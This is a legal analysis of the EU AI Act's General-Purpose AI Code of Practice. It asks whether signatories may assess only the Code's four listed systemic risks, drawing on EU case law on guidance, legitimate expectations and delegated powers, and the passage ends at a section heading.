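In the 2024 version, Article 56 used the verb "approve" only for implementing acts, which suggests that a code was approved only once the Commission had adopted such an act. *European Union publishes its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) predicted that the Commission would approve the Code this way. The Commission had encouraged this expectation, because its published Q&A on the Code linked approval by implementing act to using the Code to demonstrate compliance.

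The Commission then issued an opinion instead of an implementing act. If only an implementing act could approve a code, there was no approved code in August 2025. OpenAI and Google had signed the Code, but they would still have had to show alternative means of compliance, like Meta, which had not signed.

The alternative reading is that "approved" means "assessed as adequate". The Commission adopted this view in its guidelines of 18 July 2025. It makes better sense of Article 55(2), which would otherwise let providers rely on a code but still require alternative means from them. It also resembles the GDPR, where a supervisory authority approves a code and the Commission can separately give it general validity.

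The 2026 amendments nearly settle the question. In recital 41, lawmakers tied reliance on a code to an adequacy assessment and called approval by implementing act "not strictly necessary". They left the word "approved" in Article 55(2) but removed the only approval procedure from Article 56. A court would almost certainly not read "approved" as still meaning approval by implementing act, because the Commission could then never approve any code, and the permission to rely on one would have very little effect.

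The earlier doubt has little practical importance now. The amendments took effect six days before the Commission gained its main enforcement powers.

The solution makes the adequacy assessment more important, because it is now the only official step between a finished code and one that providers can rely on. A company could not safely rely on a revised Code until the Commission had assessed it.

### What general validity would have meant

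The Commission no longer has the power to give a code "general validity within the Union", but commentary on the Code still refers to it. Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act GPAI Model Obligations in Force* wrongly advised that the endorsement of August 2025 had already given the Code general validity. Under the 2024 text, that required an implementing act, adopted through a procedure in which a committee of member states votes, and the Commission's Opinion was not an implementing act.

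The effect the status would have had is less clear. At most, it might have made the Code binding on every provider, including those that had not signed, since "general" can mean "applying to everyone". But lawmakers would probably have said so openly if they had meant to turn a voluntary document by independent experts into law for companies that had rejected it.

A more moderate version is that the Code would have become the only way to demonstrate compliance, so Meta would have had to use it. This would explain why the Commission needed the member states' involvement. But it conflicts with the right to show alternative means of compliance, because Article 55(2) makes no exception for codes with general validity.

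The phrase could also have meant recognition across the Union, which is roughly its role in the GDPR, where it seems to come from. Under the GDPR, the Commission can extend the validity of codes that concern several member states, and companies remain free not to join. But this reading would have given the Commission a nearly useless power, because codes under the AI Act apply at Union level from the start and the Commission alone enforces the rules they concern.

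Recognition nevertheless fits the available evidence best. Lawmakers justified removing the power by citing the codes' "limited legal effect", which would be an odd description if the Commission could have made a code compulsory for the whole industry. Drafters also fairly often borrow a phrase from an older law without checking whether it is needed.

None of these meanings would have helped a company that wanted to assess only the four risks. Under the two stronger meanings, more companies would have had to carry out the Code's open search. An implementing act could not have reduced the duty in Article 55, because it cannot amend the Act. In practice, the amendment preserves the right of Meta and other non-signatories to demonstrate compliance in their own way.

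### The fallback of common rules

The 2026 amendments left one power to adopt implementing acts in Article 56, in paragraph 9. The Commission may lay down "common rules" for meeting the duties in Articles 53 and 55 if no code is ready by 2 August 2025, or if the AI Office finds the code inadequate. A committee of member states must again vote on the measure. Paragraph 9 still refers to the AI Office's assessment, although paragraph 6 now gives that task to the Commission. The mismatch is harmless because Article 3(47) treats references to the AI Office as references to the Commission.

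Common rules would bind every provider within their scope, and they may cover the issues in paragraph 2, including the types of systemic risk. The Commission could use them to require all providers, including Meta, to assess discrimination, as long as discrimination met the Act's definition of systemic risk. The Code cannot do this because it applies only to companies that choose to sign it.

It is uncertain whether the Commission can still use this power. The experts finished the Code before the deadline and the Commission found it adequate, so neither condition was met in 2025. A later finding of inadequacy should still be enough, because the deadline appears only in the first condition, and the Commission's continuing duty to monitor codes would make little sense if it could not act when one stopped working. However, one could argue that the deadline applies to both conditions and that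 the power has lapsed.

To adopt common rules, the Commission would first have to reverse its August 2025 finding that the Code was adequate, and every signatory would then lose the basis for relying on the Code. The Commission is unlikely to do this over a single missing risk when it could encourage a revision of the Code instead.

### When the Code is due for review

The Act sets no date for reviewing a code. Article 56(8) only requires the AI Office to encourage and facilitate review "as appropriate", particularly when new standards emerge. The Code is expected to be reviewed at least every two years, so the first review is due by July 2027, two years after publication.

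A review could add a fifth risk to the fixed list, so that signatories could no longer choose whether to treat it as systemic. It could also make the open search easier to check. The Act calls for codes to include key performance indicators "as appropriate", but the Code has none. BABL AI's *EU Commission Confirms General-Purpose AI Code of Practice as Adequate Tool* (2025) reported that the Commission addressed this gap in its Opinion and looked to future versions of the Code.

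Indicators would be especially useful for unlisted risks, because a careful search and a careless one can both end with the same four risks. A revised Code might require signatories to report how many other risks they considered and rejected, and which of the Act's conditions each rejected risk failed to meet. If five companies rejected discrimination because it wasn't specific to high-impact capabilities, while a sixth found that its newest model had made the problem worse, the AI Office would know which assessments to examine first.

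New requirements might not automatically apply to every current signatory. The signature form commits a company to the Code as published on 10 July 2025, so the AI Office would probably have to ask signatories to accept the revised version.

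## What the Commission's guidelines promise signatories

The adequacy finding of 1 August 2025 concerned only the Code. The Commission had explained how it would supervise signatories two weeks earlier, in Section 5 of its guidelines of 18 July. A signatory that assessed only the four specified risks might cite that section to argue that the Commission had promised to leave companies alone if they followed the Code.

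### Signatories and everyone else

In the guidelines, the European Commission calls adherence to an adequate code "a straightforward way of demonstrating compliance". For providers that adhere to one, it "will focus its enforcement activities on monitoring their adherence". It also offers them "increased trust", because it expects signatories to be open about what they do to comply.

The guidelines' statement on fines is weaker. Article 101 of the Act requires the Commission to take commitments made in a code into account. Under the guidelines, the Commission "may" treat commitments that a provider has implemented as a mitigating factor, depending on the circumstances. Because the guidelines refer to implemented commitments, a company can't expect a lower fine just for signing. A signatory that skipped the open search would have little claim to credit for identifying risks.

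According to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, providers that don't adhere to the Code must report their own measures to the AI Office and explain how those measures satisfy the Act. They may also receive more requests for information and for access to their models throughout each model's lifecycle, because the Commission expects to know less about how they comply. They send their reports through EU SEND, the secure platform that signatories use for their Model Reports.

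The Commission suggests a "gap analysis" as one way for companies to explain their measures. It compares what a company does with what the Code requires. If Meta prepared one, it would have to compare its own method of finding risks with the Code's open-ended search. If Meta had assessed only the four risks, the comparison would show an obvious gap, which Meta would have to justify. Meta could instead argue directly from the Act, but it would still face the question of why it had not assessed other risks.

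A provider that opts out of a chapter loses the benefits of signing only for the duties that chapter covers, so xAI keeps those benefits for its systemic-risk duties.

Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, argued that treating signatories visibly differently would give more companies a reason to sign, and that Meta would have to choose between the Code and heavier scrutiny. He also described the unit that supervises models with systemic risk as small. If so, the Commission's choice of focus matters a great deal, because a small unit may never reach its lower priorities. This is less worrying for unlisted risks, because the open search is part of the Code and officials who check adherence properly will check the search too.

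The Commission also does not promise to look only at whether signatories adhere to the Code. In the guidelines, it describes the AI Office's task as monitoring whether providers effectively comply with the Act, which "includes" monitoring adherence to codes. Companies that build products on a model can also complain that its provider has broken the Act, whether or not the provider signed the Code. In August, the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) announced a dedicated channel for such complaints. A recruitment software firm could use it if it found bias in a signatory's model.

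### Risks beyond the four

In the main text of the guidelines, the European Commission quotes the whole definition of systemic risk in Article 3(65), including fundamental rights and society as a whole, and leaves specific measures to codes of practice. The main text doesn't name the four specified risks or discuss the Code's list. The guidelines therefore don't settle whether discrimination is a systemic risk, but they don't support a company that wants to assess only those four risks.

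In its guidelines, the Commission expects providers to assess systemic risks continuously, from the start of the large pre-training run (the main phase of training) until people stop using the model. That is earlier than one possible starting point under the Act, when the model reaches the market. Continuous assessment also means that both signatories and companies outside the Code must reconsider a risk they have rejected if new evidence appears.

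The Commission also will not remove a model from the systemic-risk class merely because its provider has added safeguards. In its view, the model still poses the risks, and the provider must keep assessing them. That passage is about classifying models, but the same reasoning applies to identifying risks. A signatory could not rule out discrimination as a systemic risk, and so avoid assessing it, merely because it had trained its model to ignore applicants' names. It would have to test whether the training worked, which is part of assessing the risk.

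Like the Code, the guidelines count breaches of fundamental-rights law as serious incidents, so even providers that have not signed the Code may have to report harms beyond the four risks.

The clearest statement came a year later, when enforcement began and the European Commission gave examples of the large-scale harms that providers of the most advanced models must address. It listed the Code's four risks and "threats to fundamental rights". This is better evidence than a news agency's paraphrase because the Commission, which enforces the Act, published it. But the notice is short and does not explain which threats to fundamental rights meet the Act's three conditions.

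### When the Commission must follow its own guidance

The guidelines do not bind providers or courts, but they can restrict the Commission. The leading authority is *Dansk Rørindustri and Others v Commission of the European Communities* (2005), which concerned a cartel among makers of district heating pipes. The Commission had calculated the companies' fines using a method it published only after the infringements. The companies argued that they were entitled to the older method, which they said was based on their sales of the pipes.

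The Court of Justice let the Commission use the new method, but held that an institution that publishes rules on how it will act "imposes a limit on the exercise of its discretion". If the institution departs from those rules, it may breach general principles of law, such as equal treatment or the protection of legitimate expectations. In an earlier case, the Court had required an administration to give reasons for any departure from its internal rules. Here it considered that this applied even more strongly to rules aimed at businesses. How far such rules have legal effects depends on what they contain.

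The AI guidelines are also aimed at businesses. The Commission published them in all 24 official EU languages (European Commission, *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*, publication page, 2025), and Section 5 describes what companies can expect from enforcement. The Commission would therefore need a good reason to ignore a signatory's adherence to the Code and supervise it exactly as it supervises Meta, which has not signed it.

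But the guidelines bind the Commission only to what they actually say. A promise to focus on adherence to the Code doesn't stop the AI Office from asking a signatory how it searched for risks the Code doesn't list, since that question is about adherence. The principle of equal treatment wouldn't help signatories much either. If two signatories skipped the search and the Commission fined only one, that company couldn't escape liability by pointing to the other, because EU law doesn't entitle anyone to an advantage that someone else received unlawfully.

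Guidance also limits only the body that published it. The French competition authority imposed a €5 million fine over an online travel agency that Expedia set up with the railway company SNCF, according to a case summary on JD Supra. Expedia relied on a Commission notice that treats agreements below certain market shares as too minor to matter. According to the official summary in *Expedia* (2013), the Court of Justice held that a national authority could still act against an agreement below those thresholds if it appreciably restricted competition.

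National authorities don't enforce Article 55, so this matters mainly for other laws, such as those against discrimination in hiring. The Commission states in the guidelines that they do not apply to other EU laws, including those on liability. It also reserves the right to amend or withdraw the guidelines, so a signatory can't count on the present approach lasting.

### Could a signatory claim a legitimate expectation?

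EU law protects people who reasonably relied on a clear official assurance. The Court of Justice restated the test in *FVE Holýšov* (C-850/19 P, 2021), which Lexxion's *Legitimate Expectations and the “Right” to State Aid* discusses. An EU institution must have given "precise, unconditional and consistent" information, in whatever form. The Czech renewable electricity producers in the case failed the test. They relied on a 2004 letter suggesting that their subsidies were not State aid, but the Commission had given only a preliminary view of a draft scheme.

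In other EU judgments, quoted by Nordic Procurement Enforcement, the information must also come from an authorised and reliable source. According to 11KBW, the English Court of Appeal applied the EU principle in *Infinis* (2016), a case about a tax exemption for renewable energy, and also required the assurance to be lawful and the expectation to be reasonable.

The table applies these conditions to a signatory that assessed only the four risks and to one that searched properly but decided that biased recruitment was not a systemic risk.

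| Condition | Assessed only the four | Searched and rejected discrimination |
|---|---|---|
| Authorised source | Met | Met |
| Precise | No: the Commission never said that four were enough | Doubtful: it promised to focus on adherence, not to accept every conclusion |
| Unconditional | No: the promise depends on adherence to the Code | Doubtful: the company adhered, but the Commission reserved case-by-case assessment |
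| Consistent | No: the Commission has also named threats to fundamental rights | Doubtful, for the same reason |
| Compatible with the Act | No | Possibly, since the Act is unclear about discrimination |

The first signatory meets only the condition about the source. The guidelines' non-binding status does not by itself rule out an assurance, because an assurance can take any form. But the Commission made its promise to companies that adhere to the Code, and this signatory did not adhere, so even a promise never to fine adhering companies would not cover it.

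The Commission made a firmer promise in its Leniency Notice, which offered lower fines to cartel members that came forward and was also at issue in *Dansk Rørindustri*. The Commission expressly acknowledged there that the notice would "create legitimate expectations". Even so, the Court of Justice held that these covered only a percentage reduction, not the method of calculating the fine. The AI guidelines contain no such acknowledgement. The Commission writes in them that "a case-by-case assessment will always be necessary" and confirms that following a code brings no presumption of conformity.

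### Assurances that contradict the Act

If an official had gone further and told a signatory in writing that it only had to assess the four risks, the assurance would have been precise, but it would have conflicted with Article 55(1).

The Court of Justice's *Judgment of the Court (Third Chamber) of 14 July 2022* (2022), known as *Sense* after the Dutch pig farm that brought the case, shows what happens when such assurances conflict with EU law. Sense asked the Dutch agency for farm subsidies whether it qualified for payments reserved for young farmers. One of its partners had turned 41 in January 2018. Officials told the farm several times by phone, and once by email, that it qualified because she had been under 41 at some point that year. But the EU regulation required her to be no more than 40 in the year of the application.

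The Court held that nobody can rely on legitimate expectations against an "unambiguous provision" of EU law. So Sense could not get the payments, but it could still seek compensation under Dutch law for the bad advice.

The Commission's word would probably count for no more here than that of the national agency in *Sense*, although a provider might argue that it should. The Commission has no more power than a Dutch agency to waive a duty in a regulation, and in disputes with their own staff, EU institutions have not had to honour promises that disregarded the staff rules.

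The provider's better reply, that Article 55(1) is much less clear than an age limit, is partly right. The Act doesn't clearly settle whether biased recruitment is specific to high-impact capabilities, so an assurance on that point might not contradict an unambiguous provision. But the duty clearly covers systemic risks as Article 3(65) defines them, and neither article contains a list of four risks. An assurance that a company need not look for any others would contradict the clear part of the law.

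### The argument from tolerance

A lawyer for the provider would have a stronger argument if they relied on the Commission's conduct as a whole rather than on one sentence in the guidelines. The Commission found the Code adequate, offered signatories more legal certainty than other providers, and then spent a year discussing risk assessments with them. Suppose a signatory submitted a Model Report in October 2025 that covered only the four risks, and the AI Office discussed it at several meetings without mentioning discrimination. It would then look unfair to fine the signatory in 2027 for failing to search for other risks.

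This argument has some precedent. In *Ferriere San Carlo* (1987), the Commission tolerated a company's deliveries above its quota for two years, then fined the company. The Court of Justice held that the fine breached the company's legitimate expectations because the Commission had not individually warned it in good time that this tolerance was ending.

In *Dansk Rørindustri*, the Court of Justice accepted that the ban on retroactive punishment can apply to a change in enforcement policy, so the change must have been reasonably foreseeable to the company. A provider could also argue, then, that no court or authority had told it, when it assessed its model, that biased recruitment was a systemic risk.

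These arguments are serious, but the Commission has good answers to them. In *Dansk Rørindustri*, the Court declined to apply *Ferriere San Carlo* to competition law, where the Commission must be free to adjust its policy. The Court has not decided whether the AI Act is similar to competition law in this respect. More importantly, the Commission did warn AI providers. Its July 2025 guidelines said that the duties applied from the start, although it could not take enforcement action for a year, so a company could hardly read silence during that year as approval.

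In its questions and answers on the Code, the European Commission promised to treat signatories that didn't implement every commitment immediately as acting in good faith, and not to reproach them for violating the Act. On its page about signing, it wrote more cautiously that it would "not necessarily" consider them to have broken their commitments. The questions and answers also state that the Commission would enforce "full compliance with all obligations" from 2 August 2026. The leniency might therefore protect a signatory from a fine for an incomplete search in 2025, but not for one in 2027.

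A company that never searched for risks also has a weak argument that it could not foresee its obligations. The Court expects professionals to take special care in assessing the legal risks of their business, and to get legal advice if necessary. A signatory's lawyers would have found both the open search and non-discrimination in the Code. Even if the company might not have foreseen that the Commission would call biased recruitment a systemic risk, it could easily have foreseen that it had to consider whether it was one.

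The tolerance argument could help a company reduce a fine, because months of silence from the AI Office could suggest that its breach was less blameworthy. But the silence wouldn't entitle the company to skip the assessment. In *Dansk Rørindustri*, the Court held that businesses cannot expect a situation to continue if the Commission has discretion to change it.

A signatory that searched carefully for systemic risks and decided discrimination was not one could make much better use of the guidelines. It would have done what the Commission said it would check, and it could ask why the Commission had not given it the trust promised for adhering to the code. That might persuade the Commission not to fine it for a reasonable mistake. But the guidelines do not promise that the Commission will accept a signatory's view of what counts as a systemic risk, so the Commission could still disagree and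 expect the company to assess discrimination from then on.

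## Whether a code can narrow a duty set by a regulation

A signatory that cannot point to any promise by the Commission might make a bolder claim, that the Code itself changed the duty. It could argue that Article 55(1) once covered every systemic risk, but that experts have since worked out which risks matter and the Commission has found their work adequate, so the duty now extends only to those four. The case against this claim rests on the rank of the two documents:

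1. Article 55(1) requires providers to assess every possible risk that meets the definition in Article 3(65).
2. Only the EU legislature, or an act it has empowered, can change what a regulation requires.
3. The Code is neither legislation nor an act of that kind.
4. The Code therefore cannot remove a risk from the duty.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so a company that rejects it has to identify a false premise. It also has to address *SCHUFA*, where the Court of Justice held that an approved data protection code could not set conditions different from those in the law.

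### Did lawmakers leave the choice of risks to codes?

The company's best option is to challenge the premise that the duty covers every risk within the definition. Article 56(2), as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, directs the AI Office and the Board to aim for codes that cover certain issues, including "the identification of the type and nature of the systemic risks at Union level" (point (c)). Point (d) adds the measures for assessing and managing those risks, which must be "proportionate to the risks". The company could argue that lawmakers deliberately wrote a broad definition and left codes to complete it. Article 55(1) would then require providers to assess only the systemic risks that a code identifies.

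This argument is serious because it does not require the Code to outrank the Act. If it is right, the Act itself limits the duty, and the Code only fills a gap that lawmakers left.

The wording of Article 56(2) fits this reading badly. The paragraph is addressed to the AI Office and the Board, not to providers. Under it, codes should also "cover at least the obligations provided for in Articles 53 and 55", which implies that these obligations have content independent of any code. If a code set the scope of the obligations, every code would cover them fully, and the Commission would have nothing to test when it assessed whether a code was adequate.

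The Act also allows for the possibility that no code exists. If the experts had missed the deadline of 2 August 2025, Article 56(9) would have allowed, but not required, the Commission to adopt common rules. The duty in Article 55(1) would have applied from that day anyway, with no code to identify the risks. Meta has rejected the Code. If the Code defined the duty, either Meta's duty would still depend on it, or Meta and OpenAI would have different duties under the same sentence of the Act.

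Recital 116 of the Act describes a more modest role, in which codes "help to establish a risk taxonomy". A taxonomy sorts risks into types, as Appendix 1.1 of the Code does, and a company can use one without assuming it lists every risk.

The history of the Act also suggests that a code cannot narrow the duty. In 2023, France, Germany and Italy proposed self-regulation, which would have made codes the source of the companies' duties. Lawmakers instead put the duties in a regulation and provided in Article 56(1) that codes would contribute to its "proper application".

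Point (d), on proportionality, supports spending less on mild or unlikely risks, but not leaving them out of the assessment. A company could use it to make the narrower argument that the proportionate measure for such a risk is to do nothing, but it can't know how likely or severe a risk is until it has looked. Suppose a signatory lists 30 candidate risks and one analyst spends two days on each. This first review takes 60 working days, which costs little compared with training a frontier model, and the company can then concentrate its expensive testing on the few risks that need it.

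### What the Commission can change without new legislation

The Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union gives the Commission two ways to add to a law: delegated acts (Article 290) and implementing acts (Article 291). A law can empower the Commission to adopt delegated acts that supplement or amend "certain non-essential elements" of that law. The law must define the aims, content, scope and duration of this power, and only the Parliament and the Council can decide the essential elements.

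The table shows the relevant powers in the AI Act, based on Osborne Clarke's marked-up text.

| Provision | Kind of act | What the Commission can do | Effect on the risks providers must assess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 51(3) | Delegated | Amend the compute threshold and supplement the benchmarks for high-impact capabilities | Mostly indirect, through the models that fall in the class |
| Article 52(4) | Delegated | Update the criteria for designating models | Indirect, for the same reason |
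| Article 53(5) and (6) | Delegated | Specify measurement methods and amend the annexes on documentation | None |
| Article 41 | Implementing | Adopt common specifications for providers' duties | Can add detail about how to assess risks |
| Article 56(9) | Implementing | Adopt common rules if no code is ready or a code is inadequate | Can add detail about how to assess risks |

None of these powers lets the Commission amend Article 3(65) or Article 55(1). The Commission could raise the compute threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 operations. A model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations would then fall outside the presumption, and its provider might have no Article 55 duties. But a provider whose model remained classified as having systemic risk would still have to assess every systemic risk.

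The Commission's power over benchmarks could also narrow the duty, though less obviously. A systemic risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities, so a delegated act that measured those capabilities only by tests of biology and hacking might lead providers to look for risks only in those areas. The Court of Justice faced a similar problem in *Dyson* (2017). A directive required energy labels to reflect what a product consumes during use, but the Commission based the labels for vacuum cleaners on tests with an empty dust container. The Court held that the Commission could not disregard an essential element of the directive, and the General Court, the EU's lower court, annulled the Commission's act the following year. Benchmarks that excluded risks to fundamental rights would be open to the same objection, because lawmakers included those rights in the definition of systemic risk.

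Implementing acts have even tighter limits. In *Parliament v Commission* (C-65/13, 2014), the Parliament challenged Commission rules for EURES, a network of European employment services, and lost because the Court found that the rules only added detail to the underlying regulation. But the Court also held that implementing acts must respect the law's essential general aims, must be necessary or appropriate for implementing it, and may neither amend nor supplement it, "even as to its non-essential elements".

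An implementing act can help providers apply the definition in Article 3(65), but it can't lawfully exempt them from assessing a risk that meets it. Suppose the Commission adopted common rules under Article 56(9) stating that providers need to assess only the four risks. That statement would be correct, and wouldn't narrow the duty, if no other risk met the definition. If another risk did, the statement would amend Article 55(1), and the Court could annul it.

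The same limit would have applied to the Commission's former power to give a code general validity. This is true even on the ambitious reading in *The AI Act’s GPAI Code*, an analysis from early 2025 that compared the power with German labour law, under which the state can extend a collective agreement to employers that never signed it.

Article 41 provides for the case where the Commission's common specifications fall short of the statutory duty. If a member state considers that a specification does not entirely meet the Act's requirements, it must inform the Commission, which can then amend the specification. That procedure would make little sense if the specification determined what the Act required.

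### Could the Code have a higher rank than it seems?

The Code is not a delegated or implementing act, and the Commission's opinion did not make it one. Even if the Court treated the Code as part of EU law, as it treated a harmonised standard in *James Elliott*, the Code would not have the rank of a regulation. Like a harmonised standard, it could not change the law it supports.

There is also a constitutional reason not to give the experts who drafted the Code the final word. In *Meroni* (1958), the Court of Justice held that the High Authority, a predecessor of the Commission, could not delegate a power involving wide discretion to bodies under private law. Deciding which systemic risks AI providers need not assess would involve wide discretion. Later cases have relaxed *Meroni* for EU agencies with precisely defined powers, but the experts were not an agency and the Act gave them no such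 power. Courts prefer a reading that keeps a law valid, so *Meroni* also counts against the argument that Article 56(2) left the choice of risks to codes.

Hacker and colleagues report that another scholar, Palumbo, already has constitutional concerns about how much political discretion the vague concept of systemic risk gives, and to whom. Letting a code's drafters set an exhaustive list of systemic risks would make that problem worse.

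The AI Office seems to have noticed the difficulty during drafting. In a note added to the second draft, published in December 2024, it pointed out that Article 3(65) defines systemic risk and suggested that discussion of the term might belong in guidelines instead.

### Is it fair to hold a company to more than the list?

A company might accept that the Code cannot amend the Act but argue that general principles of EU law prevent the Commission from requiring it to assess anything beyond the four risks.

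#### Legal certainty

EU law requires rules to be clear enough for people to know their obligations. Article 3(65) does not obviously pass this test, given the vagueness that Carey criticises. *The Obligations of Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*, an academic analysis, finds many "inclarities, tensions and contradictions" in the rules for these models. Hacker and colleagues also describe a "convergence problem", identified by Loi, Fabbri and Ferrario, in which different disciplines can legitimately identify systemic risks in incompatible ways and regulators have no principled way to reconcile them. The list of four risks is the clearest guidance companies have, so the company would say that its duty should stop there.

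Legal certainty is a standard for judging the law, and it does not allow a company to replace the law with a clearer document. If the definition in Article 3(65) were too vague to bind anyone, the Court could interpret it more narrowly or declare it invalid. If the Court declared it invalid, providers would not have a duty to assess even the Code's four risks, because those are systemic risks only under that definition.

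A company that relies on the Code for certainty also can't follow its list of four risks and ignore its equally clear requirement to search for others.

#### Penalties without a clear legal basis

A second principle protects companies from punishment under unclear rules. In *Könecke* (1984), a case about agricultural aid, the Court held that even a non-criminal penalty needs a "clear and unambiguous legal basis". A signatory could argue that neither the Act nor the Code clearly classifies biased recruitment as a systemic risk, so the Commission cannot fine it for deciding that biased recruitment was not one.

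The Court has not read this as requiring lawmakers to list every forbidden act. AC-Treuhand, a Swiss consultancy, organised meetings and kept records for cartels of chemical producers. It did not trade in the chemicals itself, and it argued that competition law did not clearly apply to a mere adviser. In *AC-Treuhand* (2015), the Court upheld fines of €348,000. It held that courts may clarify a broad rule case by case, provided the company could reasonably have foreseen the result, if necessary with legal advice.

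On this test, as with legitimate expectations, a signatory that searched for risks and rejected discrimination for a good reason is in a much stronger position than one that never searched. The Act also gives a careful signatory some protection, because the Commission can fine a provider only for an intentional or negligent infringement, and a careful mistake about a disputed definition may be neither.

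But even a complete defence against a fine would not change the duty. If the Court ruled in 2028 that biased recruitment was a systemic risk, the signatory might escape punishment for its decision in 2026, but it would have to assess the risk from then on.

#### The point of letting companies rely on a code

The company's last argument is that Article 55(2), in which lawmakers let providers rely on a code to demonstrate compliance, must have some use. The company could say that if the Commission can always demand more, relying on a code is worthless and nobody has a reason to sign one.

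If a code gave a company no protection at all, Article 55(2) would be pointless, and EU courts avoid interpretations that make a provision pointless. MediaLaws' *The GPAI Code of Practice, a long journey not over yet* (2025) goes further and says that signatories enjoy a presumption of compliance. But it accepts that the Code does not bind the Commission when it interprets the Act, and recital 41 of the 2026 amendments has since rejected the presumption.

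A reasonable middle position is that relying on the Code protects a signatory's method more than its conclusions. If a signatory follows the Code's steps for estimating a risk and the Commission would have preferred different ones, the signatory can fairly respond that the Commission found the Code adequate, so it should not have to justify the method from the beginning. Its defence is weaker if it followed the steps but reached a conclusion that the evidence contradicts.

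This makes relying on the Code useful, because most of the work under Article 55 consists of choosing methods, running tests and documenting results. It does not help a company that assessed only the four risks the Code specifies, since the Code's method includes an open search for other risks.

### The negotiators' letter of March 2025

The dispute over narrowing the duty began while experts were still drafting the code. The first draft treated large-scale disinformation and discrimination as systemic risks, according to Meyer (2025) in *Don’t water down Europe’s AI rules to please Trump, EU lawmakers warn*. The second draft kept discrimination but replaced disinformation with large-scale manipulation that threatened fundamental rights or democratic values. The third, published on 11 March 2025, moved risks to democracy and fundamental rights to a separate list "for potential consideration".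 The official summary of changes described them as additional risks that providers "may choose to assess and mitigate in the future".

A week later, the digital rights organisation CDT objected in *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) that the list of selected risks omitted bias, discrimination and privacy, all of which recital 110 mentions.

On 25 March, eight people who had negotiated the Act wrote to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology. Seven were current or former members of the European Parliament, from four political groups. They included Brando Benifei, who had helped lead the Parliament's negotiations, and Axel Voss. The eighth, Carme Artigas, had represented the Council during Spain's presidency, so the letter had support from both sides of the negotiations.

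They complained that assessing risks to fundamental rights and democracy had become "entirely voluntary" and wrote that "this was never the intention" of the agreement. They called it "dangerous, undemocratic" to reinterpret and narrow a law through a code, and asked Virkkunen to reject any code that did so.

The letter also made a legal argument similar to the numbered one above. It cited *Parliament v Council* (C-355/10, 2012), in which the Court annulled a Council decision on how border guards should intercept boats at sea. The decision supplemented the EU's border code, but the Court held that such rules involved political choices and belonged in legislation. If the Council could not make those choices under a power to supplement the law, outside experts with no such power can hardly decide which systemic risks AI companies may ignore.

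The negotiators' account of their intentions is less useful as legal evidence. Lawmakers held their final talks in private, and the Court gives little weight to intentions that the text does not reflect. In *Antonissen* (1991), it refused to use a declaration in the Council's minutes because nothing in the legislation referred to it. The negotiators' letter is weaker still, because it was written months after the Act became law. The best evidence in the letter is the wording of Article 3(65), which can be read without relying on their account.

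Article 3(65) sets conditions for the risk as well as for the model. The letter went too far in arguing, by analogy with the Digital Services Act, that once a model is in the systemic-risk class, its risks are inherently significant and need no further narrowing. If every harm from such a model counted, the requirement that a risk be specific to high-impact capabilities would have almost no effect. The negotiators were right that a code cannot exclude fundamental rights, but not every risk to those rights is systemic.

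The Commission told Meyer that it would not take a position until it had a final draft. Marietje Schaake, a former member of the Parliament and one of the experts drafting the Code, responded favourably to what the letter said about the law's scope. The final Code partly met the objection. It left risks to fundamental rights and democracy off the fixed list, but signatories must now consider them in the open search instead of choosing whether to do so.

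Benifei seems to have found this acceptable. In July 2025, he and Michael McNamara, his co-chair on the Parliament's working group on the Act, welcomed the final text and urged every provider to sign it (CADE's *European Parliament working group welcomes GPAI Code of Practice finalisation*). They thought it balanced industry's concerns with the protection of fundamental rights. Other members still complained that it narrowed the Act. The letter is therefore good evidence against the third draft but weaker evidence against the final Code.

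### Industry's objection that the Code went too far

Industry groups criticised the same draft for the opposite reason. In March 2025, Euronews (2025) quoted a policy manager at CCIA, a technology lobby group, who thought serious problems remained. In April, the Confederation of Industry of the Czech Republic (2025) published a statement arguing that the Code "should not exceed AI Act’s provisions". In May, EuroISPA (2025), an association of internet service providers, published a joint industry statement objecting to requirements "beyond the scope of the AI Act", such as the mandatory involvement of third parties in risk assessments.

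These groups and the eight negotiators wanted opposite things, but both assumed that the Act determines how much a provider must do. A company that says a code may not add to the Act's duties will find it awkward to argue that a code may reduce them. It would do better to argue that the Act itself covers few risks, which depends on how the Act defines systemic risk rather than on what a code can do.

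*The AI Act's GPAI Code* lists three functions of codes in EU digital law: helping companies comply, developing good practice, and letting companies volunteer for more than the law requires. A company can agree to do extra work because it gives up only its own freedom. It can't agree with a group of experts to do less, because the duty protects other people, such as job applicants, who were not part of the agreement. So even if the industry groups were right that the draft exceeded the Act, their objection was mainly a reason for companies not to sign, whereas a code that fell short of the Act would leave its signatories in breach of it.

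The industry submission *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice* argued that unnecessary requirements use up "finite risk management resources" without clear benefit. Like the argument from proportionality, this is a good reason to examine the gravest risks first, but not to ignore the others.

### What a code can do to the duty in practice

The Code cannot remove a risk from Article 55, but it can influence how the Court interprets the definition of systemic risk, what the Commission can prove, and where the AI Office spends its time.

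#### Guiding interpretation

Courts sometimes use non-binding documents to interpret binding ones. In *Grimaldi* (1989), a worker in Belgium relied on two Commission recommendations to claim compensation for a hand condition that was not on the national list of occupational diseases. The Court of Justice held that the recommendations gave him no rights, but that national courts had to take them into account when interpreting other rules. The Code is not a Commission recommendation, so courts probably have no duty to consult it. But a judge interpreting a vague definition may well want to know how thirteen experts understood it.

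The judge would find mixed guidance on biased recruitment. The Code's appendices mention discrimination, which suggests that the experts thought it could be a systemic risk, but the lead drafters also wanted a strict test of specificity.

If the Court took the stricter view and held that biased recruitment was not specific to high-impact capabilities, no provider would have to assess it under Article 55. This is the only one of the three effects that can narrow the duty in law, and the narrowing would come from the Court, not the Code. In principle, the Court's interpretation of a law applies from the date the law took effect. The ruling would apply equally to Meta, which never signed the Code.

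The Court also cannot use interpretation to override clear text. It could use the Code to decide a doubtful case under the specificity condition, but not to turn a general definition of systemic risk into a list of four risks.

Companies' existing safety policies influenced what experts regarded as good practice, and the experts' Code may now influence judges. Private companies could then decide what counts as systemic risk, as Carey fears, without anyone amending the Act. The best protection is for the Court to start with the definition in Article 3(65) and treat the Code as one opinion about what it means.

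#### Serving as evidence

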